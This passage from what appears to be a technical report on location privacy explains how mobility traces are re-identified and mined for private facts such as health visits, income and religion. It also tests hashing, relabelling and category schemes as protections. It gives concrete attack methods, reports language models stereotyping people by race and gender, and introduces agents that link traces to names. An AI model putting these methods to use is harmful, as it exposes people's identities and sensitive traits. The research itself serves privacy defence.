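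Mishra and colleagues automated the search by comparing eight rotations and reflections of the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya fitted clearly best, with a correlation close to 1 when they compared larger blocks of cells. They then shifted the grid in small steps until the fit stopped improving. They describe the result as accurate to the metre, which is probably too strong, since Pintér, working from the same 500-metre cells, allows for an error of up to 500 metres in each direction. The coordinates that Mishra and colleagues print for an exhibition hall in Nagoya are about 50 km too far east. That may be a misprint, because crowds appeared in the cell they assign to the hall on the dates of six events there.

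Mishra and colleagues recovered the dates from people's routines. In the ten busiest residential cells, activity had sharp morning and evening peaks on working days and a smoother curve on days off. Five working days were usually followed by two days off, so the first day, day 0, had to be a Sunday. Five further days off fell on weekdays, one of them a Tuesday. When they compared this pattern with Japan's holidays from 2015 to 2024, the only starting date that fitted was 15 September 2019. The Tuesday was a one-off holiday for the emperor's enthronement.

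Day 27 then falls on 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan. The publishers had attributed the low activity on day 27 to a natural disaster, without naming it. The calendar fits less exactly than the paper suggests, because its own table also classes day 59, an ordinary Wednesday, as a day off. The matches with five holidays and the typhoon still outweigh this one mismatch.

### What the real map adds to the risk

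Outsiders know addresses and dates, but they need the map to translate this knowledge into the dataset's terms. Once they have recovered the map, the measures in the previous section apply. This does not change unicity, because a trace is equally unusual whether its cells are labelled with coordinates such as (69, 110) or with addresses.

Mishra and colleagues found that one random point singled out about 13% of people and two points about 97%. If an attacker knew the times only approximately, two points were enough in roughly 75% to 90% of cases, depending on how precise the times were. Home and work cells together singled out 68% of people. Adding the person's next most frequent place raised this to 91%, and adding the next two raised it to 98%.

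Even one remote place can single a person out or leave only a few candidates. About 2,000 people had been in a cell that nobody else in the dataset visited, and about 11,000 in a cell with at most ten visitors. The paper also looked at cells containing sensitive venues, such as hospitals, places of worship and nightclubs. Among people who had been in such cells, the three of these cells they visited most were enough to single out more than half. This result measures uniqueness and is weak evidence of illness or faith, because a 500-metre cell with a hospital also contains many other places.

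These figures describe uniqueness within the dataset, which Pintér estimates covers about 1% of the area's population. As with the credit-card data, a person who is unique in the sample may not be unique in the whole population. Mishra and colleagues chose not to link any trace to a real person, and they informed the dataset's publishers and Japan's data protection authority. In November 2025 anyone could still download the files from the research archive Zenodo, under the title *YJMob100K* (2024).

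### Noise, random answers and shuffled cells

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether stronger protections would have worked. The first, geo-indistinguishability, moves each point by a random distance so that nearby places give similar results. With noise set for a radius of 1 km, Nagoya was still the best match. Estimates of where people live became only somewhat less accurate, because the errors partly cancel out over many visits to the same place.

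The second protection, randomised response, sometimes replaces the true cell with a random one. With *k* cells, it reports the true cell with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}$$

where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε of 2 or less, the attacker recovered far fewer people's home and work cells, but the population map became badly distorted. At 6 or more the map was good again, and so was the attack.

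In a rough calculation with all 40,000 cells in use and ε = 8, only 7% of reports are true. But someone with 300 night-time records would still appear in their home cell about 21 times, and hardly any other cell would come up more than once because the false reports would be spread across so many cells. At ε = 2, the home cell would probably not appear at all.

The third protection shuffled the cells separately for each person. This made home and work much harder to locate and left the data almost useless for most purposes. Yet the correlation with Nagoya's population map was still about 0.4, well above the correlation for any other city. This is surprising because a completely random shuffle for each person should spread the total activity evenly over the grid. According to the paper, the shuffle preserved how often people visited each cell, which may explain the remaining signal. The result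 is therefore poor evidence that the city could still be identified if each person's cells were given fresh random labels.

### Recognising a routine without a map

Version C has no coordinates or distances, but its place labels still reveal when the person returns to the same place. An attacker with an older, named record of someone's movements can compare the routine in that record with the one in Version C.

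The simplest method matches people by how often they visit each place. Naini and colleagues used it to identify individuals in datasets of a few hundred people, according to *Quantifying Privacy Loss of Human Mobility Graph Topology* (Manousakas, Mascolo and colleagues, 2018). The method requires each label to refer to the same place in both records. Manousakas and colleagues removed this requirement by comparing only the graph of a person's moves, in which each place is a node and each move from one place to another is an arrow.

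One study used records from 1,500 smartphones, covering 430 days on average. Each phone's records had their own random labels for the phone towers, so the labels could not be matched across phones. A tower counted as a place if the phone stayed there for at least 15 minutes, and the researchers kept the order of visits but discarded the times. The graph of the ten most visited places was unique for 93% of the phones. With fifteen places, every graph was unique.

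The number of possible graphs grows extremely fast as places are added. Five places can be connected with arrows in 9,608 different ways, and eight places in enough ways for everyone on Earth to have a different graph. People's actual graphs are less varied, because almost everyone travels from home to work and back.

A unique graph can identify someone only if it stays similar from month to month. Manousakas and colleagues therefore split each phone's record in two and tried to match the later part to the earlier one. Their best method ranked the 1,500 candidates by the similarity of the shortest paths between places, taking into account how often the person visited the places at each end. On average the right person came 140th, compared with 750th for random guessing. The right person was among the first ten in 10% of cases and among the first 200 in 80%.

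To express this as a loss of privacy, the researchers gave each candidate a probability inversely proportional to their rank. The right person's probability was typically 3.52 times the 1 in 1,500 expected by chance. That is still only about 0.23%, which corresponds to a rank of about 54th. The attack narrows the list of candidates far more often than it identifies the person.

In *Influence of tracking duration on the privacy of individual mobility graphs*, Wiedemann, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested how the length of location records affects privacy. Their results are relevant to prompts because a prompt may contain only a week of history. They used a year of tracking data from up to 137 participants in a Swiss railway study and built graphs without coordinates from periods of 1 to 28 weeks. They then compared features of the graphs, such as how many connections each place had and how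 often the person repeated the same trip.

The right person ranked first in 0.41% to 20.97% of cases, depending on the lengths of the two periods. Guessing would succeed about 0.75% of the time, so the worst combinations were no better than a guess. With one week matched against one week, the right person was in the top ten in 19.4% of cases, compared with 7.6% by chance. With 28 weeks on each side, the right person's average rank was 17th, compared with 62nd by chance.

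When the researchers matched records from different four-week periods, the success rate fell as the gap between the periods grew, but levelled off after about 16 weeks. With a gap of a year, it was still more than half the original rate. The researchers recommend that data holders limit the tracking period or regularly replace user IDs.

The example week shows why short records are hard to match. Its graph has the workplace in the middle, with the pool, the clinic and the church around it. Many people with a job and three other outings would have the same graph. Both studies also searched small groups, whereas a provider's logs could contain millions of people. The graph from a single prompt is therefore a weak clue. But Version C also includes categories and exact times, which the attackers in these studies did not use.

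### Deleting, hashing and relabelling

A forecaster can hide venue IDs by deleting them or by other methods, which differ in how much information they leave for an attacker. None of these methods works if the coordinates remain, because the attacker can use the coordinates to look up the venue.

Deleting the ID without replacing it prevents a lookup. But without coordinates or labels, the prompt no longer shows whether two visits to a gym were to the same gym, which is part of the information needed for the forecast.

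Hashing uses a fixed formula to turn the ID into a scrambled string. The formula is hard to run backwards, but an attacker who knows it can hash every ID in the place database and see which result matches. A city has perhaps a million venues, so an ordinary laptop could do this in seconds. New York used hashes to hide the taxi IDs in the trip records behind the celebrity cases. Pintér recounts that outsiders recovered the IDs and, with them, the drivers' identities. Adding a secret key to the formula stops this attack for anyone without the key and makes the result equivalent to a random label.

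If the forecaster uses one random label per place for all users, nobody can decode the label from a database alone. But it still means the same place in everyone's record, so unicity does not change. In the five-person table in the previous section, replacing "School" with "P1" everywhere leaves every count the same. An attacker who knows of one visit can also decode that place's label in every record. For example, an attacker who visits the clinic with the app running, and later finds their own record in a leaked log, learns the clinic's label and can pick out all the other patients. With enough users, an attacker may also be able to identify places from the busiest labels and the flows between them.

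If each user gets fresh labels, so that the clinic is P3 for one person and P8 for another, decoding one person's record does not help an attacker decode another's. The attacker can still match the graph of moves, as in the phone-tower study, and can follow one person's labels from prompt to prompt.

The forecaster can also draw new labels for every request. The model can still detect repeat visits within a prompt, and the forecaster keeps a temporary table to translate the answer back. Labels from different prompts no longer match, so the attacker cannot use them to build a longer graph.

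The table compares these options for a record without coordinates or distances.

| Treatment of the venue ID | Can a place database decode it? | Can an attacker compare places between users? | Can an attacker follow a place from prompt to prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | No | No | No |
| Hashed without a key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One label for all users | No, but one known visit can | Yes | Yes |
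| Fresh labels per user | No | No | Yes |
| Fresh labels per request | No | No | No |

A "no" in the table applies only to the ID or label itself. Even if labels change with each request, anyone who holds two of a person's prompts can match the stays that appear in both and work out which new label replaced which old one. The swimming-club member from the previous section can search without labels for a swimming pool at 18:35 on Tuesday, because version C keeps both the category and the time.

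## How far categories in place of venues lower re-identification

In version C, the swimming-club member can no longer search for her own pool, so she gets swimmers from every pool in the city. Version D widens the group further, because "leisure" also covers cinemas, gyms and parks. In experiments on real records, replacing venues with categories made people much harder to identify. Attackers still often named the right person, but they were choosing among a few hundred people at most.

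### A week of check-ins without its venues

In *MARC*, May Petry, Leite da Silva and colleagues (2020) came closest to directly testing the effect of deleting venue IDs. They trained a neural network on weeks of Foursquare check-ins labelled with the user who made them, then had it identify the user for unlabelled weeks from the same people. One dataset covered 193 people in New York and the other covered 498 people around the world. Each week had at least ten check-ins, and the network trained on two-thirds of the weeks, or about 11 per person in New York.

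With every field included, the best version of the network identified the right user for 98.6% of the New York weeks and 99.1% of the worldwide weeks. May Petry and colleagues then replaced each venue ID with one of ten broad categories, such as "College & University", and removed the coordinates. The best results fell to 74.9% for New York and 82.0% worldwide. Random guessing would succeed about 0.5% of the time in New York and 0.2% worldwide.

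These stripped records contained more than version D does. They kept the hour and weekday of each check-in, along with the venue's price tier and Foursquare rating. Price and rating together can act as a partial venue ID. For example, a regular at a cheap bar rated 9.3 is almost as easy to trace as if the records still included the bar's ID. Counting missing values, the rating could take 62 values and the price tier five, so with ten categories there were 3,100 possible combinations for New York's 13,848 venues.

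Two older models, given only the sequence of categories without times, prices or ratings, identified the right user for 33% to 35% of the weeks. These figures may understate how much categories reveal by themselves, because the models were weak. Even with venue IDs, they reached only 48% and 54% in New York, where the newer network reached 98.6%.

Given coordinates but no IDs, categories or times, the network still identified the right user for 93.8% of the New York weeks and 96.7% of the worldwide ones. Deleting the venue ID but leaving the coordinates, as in version B, therefore protected hardly anyone in this test.

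### Fine types, twelve categories and seven

An experiment by researchers who work on detecting stress in students shows how much the breadth of categories matters. They looked up GPS positions in their own copy of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, and noted the type of place, such as a dormitory or a bakery. They then grouped these types into twelve categories (such as "food and drink" and "culture and tourism") or into seven: home, school, shop, workplace, recreation, travel and others.

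The test covered 83 people from the Beijing GeoLife data, each of whom had over 18 hours of data on more than five days. A classifier, a program that sorts records into classes, tried to identify the user behind a single day, mainly from how long the person had spent at each kind of place. The table gives the range of results as the attacker's share of labelled days rose from 20% to 80%.

| What the attacker sees of each day | Days assigned to the right user | Balanced accuracy |
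|---|---|---|
| Fine location types | 96–99% | 82–97% |
| Twelve categories | 40–52% | 18–32% |
| Seven categories | 36–47% | 15–26% |
| Summary of the raw coordinates | 51–63% | 32–52% |

Balanced accuracy is the success rate for each user, averaged over all users. It matters here because some users record far more days than others. If one of the 83 users supplied 30% of the days, a classifier that always named that user would get 30% of the days right, but its balanced accuracy would be 1.2%, the same as for random guessing. With seven categories, the attacker's balanced accuracy was 12 to 22 times that of random guessing.

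Most of the protection came from the first grouping, from fine types to twelve categories. When the attacker had labels for 80% of the days, this grouping lowered balanced accuracy from 96% to 32%. Reducing the twelve categories to seven lowered it only to 25%. On this evidence, a forecaster who needs to tell a restaurant from a shop gives up little privacy by using twelve categories instead of seven.

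In the last row of the table, the location types did better than the coordinates they came from because the attacker had only five summary statistics of each day's latitudes and longitudes (the mean, the minimum, the maximum and two measures of spread). The average position for a day split between a flat and an office can be somewhere the person never went. An attacker with the full coordinates could look up the location types and do at least as well, so the figures of 51% to 63% probably understate the risk from raw GPS by a wide margin.

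The first row may overstate the risk from fine categories, because it is unclear whether the "raw location types" included place names. The researchers mostly describe them as types, but they also treat the result as a warning against sharing place names. If names were included, the row measures the risk from something closer to venue IDs.

An OpenStreetMap type can act as a label for a particular place even without a name. The types in the researchers' other dataset included "manhole", "flagpole", "tree" and "fire alarm box". If the nearest mapped object to someone's bed is a fire alarm box, that type appears in their record every night and rarely in anyone else's. The fine categories in version C, such as "clinic" and "church", come from a tidier list and would probably identify people less often than 96% to 99% of the time.

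How much broad categories hide also depends on who sorts venue types into them. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, sort 103 types into the seven categories, and it matched their labels for 94. It put clinics and churches under "others", along with hotels and public toilets. This would hide two of the school worker's four stays better than version D does, though partly by mistake, since the researchers had put clinics under "workplace". Such mistakes don't otherwise confuse an attacker, because every clinic goes into the same wrong category.

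### A timetable can identify as well as a place

The same researchers ran their test on StudentLife, a dataset of students at Dartmouth College in the United States. From the summary of raw coordinates, the classifier identified the right student for 57% to 73% of the days. From the protected record, which consisted mainly of hours spent in each of the seven categories, it identified the right student for 15% to 25% of the days and had the right student among its first five guesses for 38% to 52%.

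Adding class schedules, deadlines, the number of places visited and how often the student returned to them raised the success rate to between 19% and 41%. The class schedule was the most identifying feature, revealing about twice as much about who a student was as the next one, time spent at home. If someone removes every venue from a record but leaves a distinctive timetable, one of the record's most identifying parts therefore remains.

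Stress detection was almost as accurate with the protected record as with the fuller one, at 67% against 68%. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because total hours per category do not show the order of visits. A forecasting prompt usually includes that order and the visits' starting times. Both would give an attacker more information than these tests did, so attacks on a prompt with the same categories may succeed more often than they did on the protected records.

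### Which venues give people away

In *Privacy and the City*, Rossi, Williams and colleagues (2015) kept the venue IDs but let the attacker see check-ins from only one category at a time. Their data covered 20,785 Foursquare users in 17 urban regions of the United States. The attacker had a labelled history for each user in a region, then received one to ten unlabelled check-ins and chose the user most likely to have made them.

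To do this, the attacker estimated the probability that a check-in by user *v* would be at venue *c*:

$$P(c \mid v) = \frac{N_c^v + \alpha}{N^v + \alpha L}$$

Here $N_c^v$ is the number of times the user checked in at that venue in the labelled history, $N^v$ is the user's total number of check-ins there, and *L* is the number of venues. The small constant α keeps the probability above zero for venues the user has never visited. The attacker multiplied these probabilities over all the unlabelled check-ins and picked the user with the highest product.

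Suppose one user made 8 of 40 check-ins at a certain bakery. Ignoring α, each unlabelled check-in at that bakery multiplies this user's score by 0.2, while the score of someone who has never been there drops almost to zero. If the bakery is replaced with the category "food", the factors hardly differ between users, because almost everyone has many "food" check-ins. The attacker then needs many more check-ins to tell people apart.

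When the attacker had only a few check-ins, visits to residences identified people best. Travel venues, such as stations and airports, were the least revealing. But with ten check-ins, visits to shops alone identified 80% of users on average. Hiding visits to homes therefore does little to protect someone whose visits to shops remain visible.

With ten check-ins, the attack worked less well where many users shared few venues (the correlation between its success and the number of users per venue was −0.69). Colleges were the least revealing category in Boston, which has a large student population. The most popular 10% of venues identified 62% of users, and the least popular 10% identified 80%. Isolated venues were also more revealing than those in dense areas. How widely users spread their check-ins made no difference, which suggests that exposure depends as much on what other people do as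 on the user's own habits.

Categories protect people partly because there are fewer categories than venues, so more users share each one. Rossi and colleagues' data for the New York region covered 4,744 users and 24,783 venues, or about five venues per user. If ten categories replaced the venues, there would be about 474 users per category. The protection disappears when a category is rare. If a city has only one ice rink, the category "ice rink" identifies it just as a venue ID would.

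### From 83 suspects to a city

In all these tests, the attacker had labelled records for everyone on a short list and knew that the target was on it. The app's operator is in a similar position but has a much longer list.

Success on a short list can also be misleading. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) notes that identification systems that perform well in laboratory tests can fail in practice, and proposes a way to forecast how well a technique will work at scale. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that the risk of re-identification from exact location points falls only slowly as a dataset grows. It probably falls much faster for categories, because many more people share them.

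In the GeoLife test, with seven categories and labels for 20% of the days, the attacker needed a list of about 18 of the 83 users to include the right one 80% of the time. When the list did include the right user, up to about a fifth of the other users fitted the data better. If the same share held in a city of a million people, the list would need about 200,000 names.

The attacker ranked the right user first among 83 people on 36% of the days, but this doesn't show that it could pick that user out of a whole city. Suppose one person in a thousand fits a given day better than the person who lived it. A group of 82 rivals would contain no such person 92% of the time, so the attacker would usually succeed. In a city of a million, about 1,000 people would fit better. A test with 83 people can't distinguish this case from one where the right person would still come first in the city.

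### The example week among a million people

A rough calculation can show what larger numbers do to the school worker's week. Take a city of a million people and suppose that a known share of them matches each of the four facts in the record. If the facts are independent, so that matching one makes nobody more or less likely to match another, the expected number of other people with the same week is

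$$E = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

where *N* is the population and each *p* is the share that matches one fact. The shares in the table are invented. The columns headed "still matching" show how many people remain after each fact.

| Fact | Version C: share | Still matching | Version D: share | Still matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's swim | 1% | 10,000 | 30% | 300,000 |
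| Thursday's clinic visit | 0.5% | 50 | 3% | 9,000 |
| Sunday's church visit | 10% | 5 | 10% | 900 |
| Work at a school | 3% | 0.15 | 20% | 180 |

With 0.15 expected matches, there is about an 86% chance that nobody else in the city had a matching week. Version C contains no venue ID, coordinate or name, but it would probably still single this person out to an attacker who knew all four facts. In version D, about 180 other people would also match, so the same attacker would pick the right person less than 1% of the time.

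The swimming-club member knows only about the swim and the job. These two facts match 300 other people in version C and 60,000 in version D. In version A, she can also search for her own pool and the right school. If the city has 30 pools and 200 schools, there are 6,000 possible pairs. Spread evenly, the 300 people would average 0.05 per pair, so she would usually find only one matching week. Replacing the two venues with their categories therefore multiplies the expected number of other matches by 6,000.

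The target loses much of this protection if the person trying to identify them knows exact times. If the 300 people arrived at their pools at times spread evenly over half an hour, knowing the exact minute would narrow the group to ten. A fellow swimmer is unlikely to remember the minute, but an app's operator has a record of it.

### Where independence fails

People's activities are correlated. Someone who works at a school finishes early enough to swim at 18:35, and colleagues and couples often swim or go to church together. If each of the last three facts were twice as common among people who matched the facts before it, the group would be eight times as large, leaving 1.2 other people in version C and 1,440 in version D.

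Some activities also make each other less likely. A person ill enough to need a clinic on Thursday may well have skipped the pool on Tuesday, so fewer people match both. To tell which effect is stronger, one would have to count the people who match the whole combination, as a unicity test does, because the separate shares are not enough.

An average also hides the higher risk to people with unusual routines. A night nurse's working week in version D would read "Health; night" five times. If only 0.5% of people had such a week, compared with the 20% who have education mornings, the group of 180 would shrink to four or five people. The same broad categories therefore protect a teacher much better than a night nurse.

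More weeks of data also shrink the group. If each week were independent of the last, two weeks of version D would leave only 0.03 other people in it. The real effect is much smaller because the second week repeats most of what the first revealed. Someone who works at a school, swims and goes to church one week will probably do the same the next.

Departures from the routine, such as a dentist's appointment or a week without swimming, do more to tell people apart. If each new week ruled out half of the people who still matched, the group of 180 would fall below one after eight more weeks. If each new week ruled out nine-tenths of them, three more weeks would be enough.

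To use the extra weeks, an attacker must know what the person did in them and be able to link the records. An attacker can link overlapping prompts even if they contain only broad categories, although short and ordinary histories would produce false matches. Sending one week at a time therefore limits what each prompt reveals but not what two months of stored prompts reveal together.

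## What a trace reveals about a person who is not named

In the invented city of a million people, about 180 others share the school worker's week in version D, so an attacker could hardly tell whose week it is. But all of those weeks include a health visit on Thursday evening, and an attacker can use that fact without knowing the person's name. For example, a forecasting app returns its answer to the user the prompt was about, so anyone who can change the answer can add an advert for health insurance.

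### From stays to private facts

The first step is to find where a person sleeps and works. For *LIMP*, a paper on guessing the purpose of each stay, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) hired ten undergraduates to do this by hand. The students marked a place as home if people could live there and the person often stayed from night until the next morning, and as the workplace if the person regularly spent working hours there. They labelled the remaining stays by venue type and time, so a restaurant at lunchtime meant eating out.

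The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, do the same task on more data. They used its answers to train Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model, which did about as well. Anyone with a log of traces could therefore label millions of stays cheaply on their own computers.

The length of a stay can change what it suggests. The school worker's stays of more than eight hours suggest a member of staff or a pupil. Short, regular stops at a school can be a sign of a parent dropping off a child (Uğurel, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*).

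For health, repetition matters more. Suppose 1% of people have a condition that takes them to a clinic in 90% of weeks, and everyone else goes in 3% of weeks. After *n* weeks in a row with a clinic visit, the probability that the person has the condition is

$$P_n = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9^n}{0.01 \times 0.9^n + 0.99 \times 0.03^n}$$

This gives 23% after one week and 90% after two. The 90% figure is too high if ordinary visits also come in pairs, as when a sprained ankle needs a follow-up appointment. Even so, a second week of history can turn a weak guess about someone's health into a fairly strong one.

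### What versions C and D still disclose

The table shows what a reader could conclude from the school worker's week without knowing who the person is.

| Private fact | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a school | Likely, though a pupil would have similar hours | Possible, but a parent's drop-offs would look the same |
| Had a medical visit | Yes, 35 minutes at a clinic on Thursday | Yes, on Thursday evening |
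| Goes to church | Likely, from 80 minutes in a church on Sunday morning | Possible, from a weekend morning at a "community" place |

Version D hides the job better than the medical visit, because many kinds of people go to schools in the morning but "health" has few other meanings. The church is in between. "Community" could also mean a town hall, but most government offices close at weekends, so a place of worship or community centre is more likely.

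The broader categories help against the swimming-club member, who knows only about the job and the swim. Those two facts match 60,000 other people in version D. If 3% of them, or 1,800 people, had an evening health visit on Thursday, she cannot conclude that the person she knows was one of them. The model provider can read about the health visit directly in the prompt, however many other people match.

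### Guessing the kind of place from position and time

Deleting the venue categories would not fully solve this, because an attacker can try to guess them. Wiedemann, Kounadi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where you go is who you are*, using Foursquare check-ins from New York and Tokyo. They left out home and work and sorted the other venues into 12 categories, including nightlife and spiritual centres. They then moved each point by a random distance of up to 100 metres and trained a classifier to guess the category for people who were not in its training data.

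The classifier counted the venues of each kind near a check-in and measured the distance to the closest ones. It also used the hour, whether it was a weekend, how often the person returned and how long they went before checking in somewhere else. Wiedemann and colleagues repeated the test on data from a Swiss tracking study, in which participants had labelled their own stays with five broad categories, such as work and leisure.

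| Evidence used | Right category, New York and Tokyo | Right category, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 15.9% | 37.0% |
| Times only | 34.4% | 55.3% |
| Blurred position only | 58.0% | 54.1% |
| Both | 61.6% | 61.8% |

Times alone roughly doubled the success rate in New York and Tokyo, so a prompt with exact times but no coordinates or categories would still reveal something about what the person was doing. The overall rates are a weaker guide to visits to clinics and churches. When the researchers blurred the positions more strongly, the classifier labelled many places as restaurants or transport, so it would miss many of the rarer and more sensitive visits.

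The attacker can combine these guesses into a profile, the share of a person's visits that goes to each category. In the experiments, averaging the classifier's probabilities across visits produced clearly more accurate profiles than counting only the most likely category for each visit. Suppose the classifier gives each of ten evening visits a 50% chance of being dinner, 40% of being nightlife and 10% of being shopping. Counting only the most likely category gives ten dinners and no nightlife. Averaging gives nightlife a 40% share, or about four of the ten visits, although the attacker can't tell which four.

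Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that the privacy risk becomes negligible once the blur reaches about 200 metres. That fits their test of matching profiles to users, where the attacker's typical advantage over random guessing fell from 11-fold at 100 metres to under fourfold at 200. It fits the category results less well, since the classifier still got the category right for about half of the New York visits at 200 metres.

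However, the check-in data probably make the task too easy, because every visit was to a venue on the attacker's map. A friend's flat would not be on that map. When the attacker used OpenStreetMap instead of Foursquare's venue list, the success rate at 100 metres fell from 61.6% to 50.3%. In the Swiss data, position and times together revealed little more than the times alone.

### Income, age and occupation

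Wang and colleagues tested whether the overall pattern of a trace, rather than any single stay, reveals a person's income, gender, age or type of job. They reduced the trace of each of their 5,000 Shenzhen residents to 18 numbers describing things like how far the person ranged, how regular their hours were and how often they returned to the same places. They then used a conventional classifier, rather than a language model, to try to predict each attribute.

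They report the results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one person with above-median income and one without, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the first person the higher score:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{above}} > s_{\text{below}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{above}} = s_{\text{below}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every pair correctly. Suppose three people with high incomes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two with low incomes score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a high-income person with a low-income one, and the high-income person scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

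| Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| Income above the median | 0.708 |
| Male | 0.559 |
| Aged 40 or over | 0.555 |
| White-collar job | 0.545 |

If the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.708 means that the classifier could sort about 65% of people correctly by income. For gender, the figure would be about 54%. So the traces revealed something about income and very little about the other three attributes.

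A classifier that is often wrong about individuals can still be useful to an advertiser, who can pick only the people with the highest scores. Under the same assumptions, about 80% of the top-scoring tenth would have above-median incomes.

The test's eighteen summary numbers leave out most of what is in a trace, including the order of the visits, so a better method might recover more. The test could also overstate how much a trace reveals about real income, because the data's supplier derived the attributes. If the supplier estimated income partly from people's movements, the classifier would have been recovering some of that estimate.

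The order of visits does seem to help. Uğurel and colleagues used travel surveys from the Seattle region, in which more than 5,000 people per survey reported both their trips and their personal details. They drew each person's trips as a graph of purposes, such as home, school and gym, without venue names. One of their measures was the entropy of the trips,

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{x_i}{T}\log_2\frac{x_i}{T}$$

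where $x_i$ is the number of trips from one particular purpose to another and *T* is the total number of trips. Someone who only commutes back and forth has an entropy of 1, while someone who divides their trips evenly among eight such pairs has an entropy of 3. Adding measures like this improved the predictions of age, gender, income and household structure. The surveys also recorded how people travelled and with whom, which a forecasting prompt usually leaves out.

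Language models can attempt the same inferences without any training on labelled traces. *HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gave two small models a week of visits with venue names and times. The models first listed the facts, then described the person's habits, and finally guessed their age, income and education. The better model chose the right age group 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four groups. It chose the right income bracket out of six 29% of the time (17% at random) and the right education level out of five 25% of the time (20% at random).

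These results are weak evidence in either direction. The 6,000 people were synthetic, so their habits reflected their incomes only as far as the simulation linked the two. Both models were also very small by 2026 standards, and a leading model might do much better on real traces.

### One position, ten photos and a calendar

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) let people judge inferences about themselves. They built an app, Priva-See, which 465 people in the United States installed. It collected their contacts, calendar entries, ten photos and current position, but no location history. Open models from Meta drafted inferences from each kind of data, and a further step chose five per person that seemed sensitive, specific and accurate.

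Participants rated 48.8% of Priva-See's inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that data brokers got people's gender and age group right 24.4% of the time. The comparison is loose because some of Priva-See's inferences were much easier, such as a guess that someone owns a home in a suburb.

Location appeared in the models' stated reasoning more often than any other kind of data, at 36.3%, while photos appeared least often, at 15.1%. Inferences were most accurate when the stated reasoning mentioned telephone area codes (62.3%), calendar entries (59.3%), contacts (53.9%) or screenshots (52.9%); location was not among these top sources. A model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so these figures allow only a rough comparison of the sources.

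The examples show why location did worse. One calendar contained an ultrasound appointment, and another had an entry celebrating two months on a drug for attention deficit disorder. A photo showed an insurance card with its policy number. From the phone's position, the models could reason only about the neighbourhood, so they guessed that someone was a Democrat because of how the area voted, or a Mormon because many Mormons lived nearby.

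The study therefore provides little evidence about what a location history reveals. Most of the inferences in this section depend on a person's routine, which a single position can't show. In 3.4% of the errors, the models mistook the person's current position for their home; one participant was at a doctor's office. A week of location history would have prevented that mistake by showing where the participant spent the nights, and it would have shown the doctor's office as a separate visit.

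### When the inference is wrong

The most common error in the Priva-See study was a wrong assumption about money (33.3% of errors). The models often assumed that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy too. The participants were poorer than the general population, which probably made this mistake more common. In another 11.9% of errors, the models attached a fact to the wrong person, such as a husband's income to his wife.

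Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences such a system made about them, but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One person with little money worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the app's estimate of their income. Software can make similar errors with a location trace when it matches a stay to the wrong venue.

Other errors come from what a model assumes about groups of people. In an early test, *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility* (Wu and Wang, 2024) gave three models a person's first name and asked which of four places the person had most likely visited. Two of the places suggested wealth, such as a resort or an art gallery, and two suggested poverty, such as a soup kitchen or a thrift store. When the prompt included race and gender, GPT-4o chose a wealthy place for 95.2% of white men and 32.9% of Black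 men.

A second set of questions offered career-related places, such as an employment centre, alongside everyday ones, such as a grocery shop. GPT-4o chose a career-related place about six times as often for white men as for white women. In a national travel survey, trips to work made up 12.8% of white men's trips and 9.4% of white women's. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because most people don't work at an employment centre.

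The format of the questions also exaggerates differences. If a model gives a gallery a 55% probability for one person and 45% for another, but always chooses the likelier place, it will choose the gallery every time for the first person and never for the second. The result is still a concern, because a forecasting app that shows only the top prediction exaggerates differences in the same way.

Wu and Wang's prompts contained no traces, so their study could not show whether a person's actual movements would override the stereotype. In a newer experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model up to six days of real history. Adding age, gender, occupation and income still changed the model's first choice in 27.9% of cases. For 800 people, the researchers also replaced the attributes with someone else's, and the share of correct forecasts fell from 20.4% to 15.0%. Forecasts with the right attributes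 were not detectably better than forecasts without any. A company that adds a guessed profile to the prompt therefore risks worse forecasts for people whose attributes it guesses wrong.

Newer tests have also looked at recommendations and decisions. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) found that models recommended systematically different venues depending on the user's income, age, sex and residential status. Some of these differences may be useful, since people on low incomes may want cheaper restaurants, but they become a problem when the model is wrong about someone's income.

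*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) tested 804 combinations of an everyday activity with race, gender identity or political ideology, and identified 506 cases of implicit bias. The researchers were looking for such cases, so the count is not an estimate of how often bias occurs in ordinary use. One example is a travel agent program that books a two-stop flight instead of a direct one because it assumes that the user won't pay more. The traveller would see only the flight, and would have no reason to suspect that the program had guessed their income wrongly.

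## Language-model agents that link a trace to a name

None of the inferences in the previous section requires a name. Someone who wants to link a trace to a name usually does so through the person's home. They work out where the phone is at night, find the address, find out who lives there, and decide which resident carries the phone. For a long time this took a skilled analyst, because each step relies on a different source and someone has to notice when two sources disagree. In 2026, researchers showed that language-model agents can carry out all of these steps. An agent is a program in which a model searches the web, reads the results and chooses its next step.

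### Naming drivers in 2007

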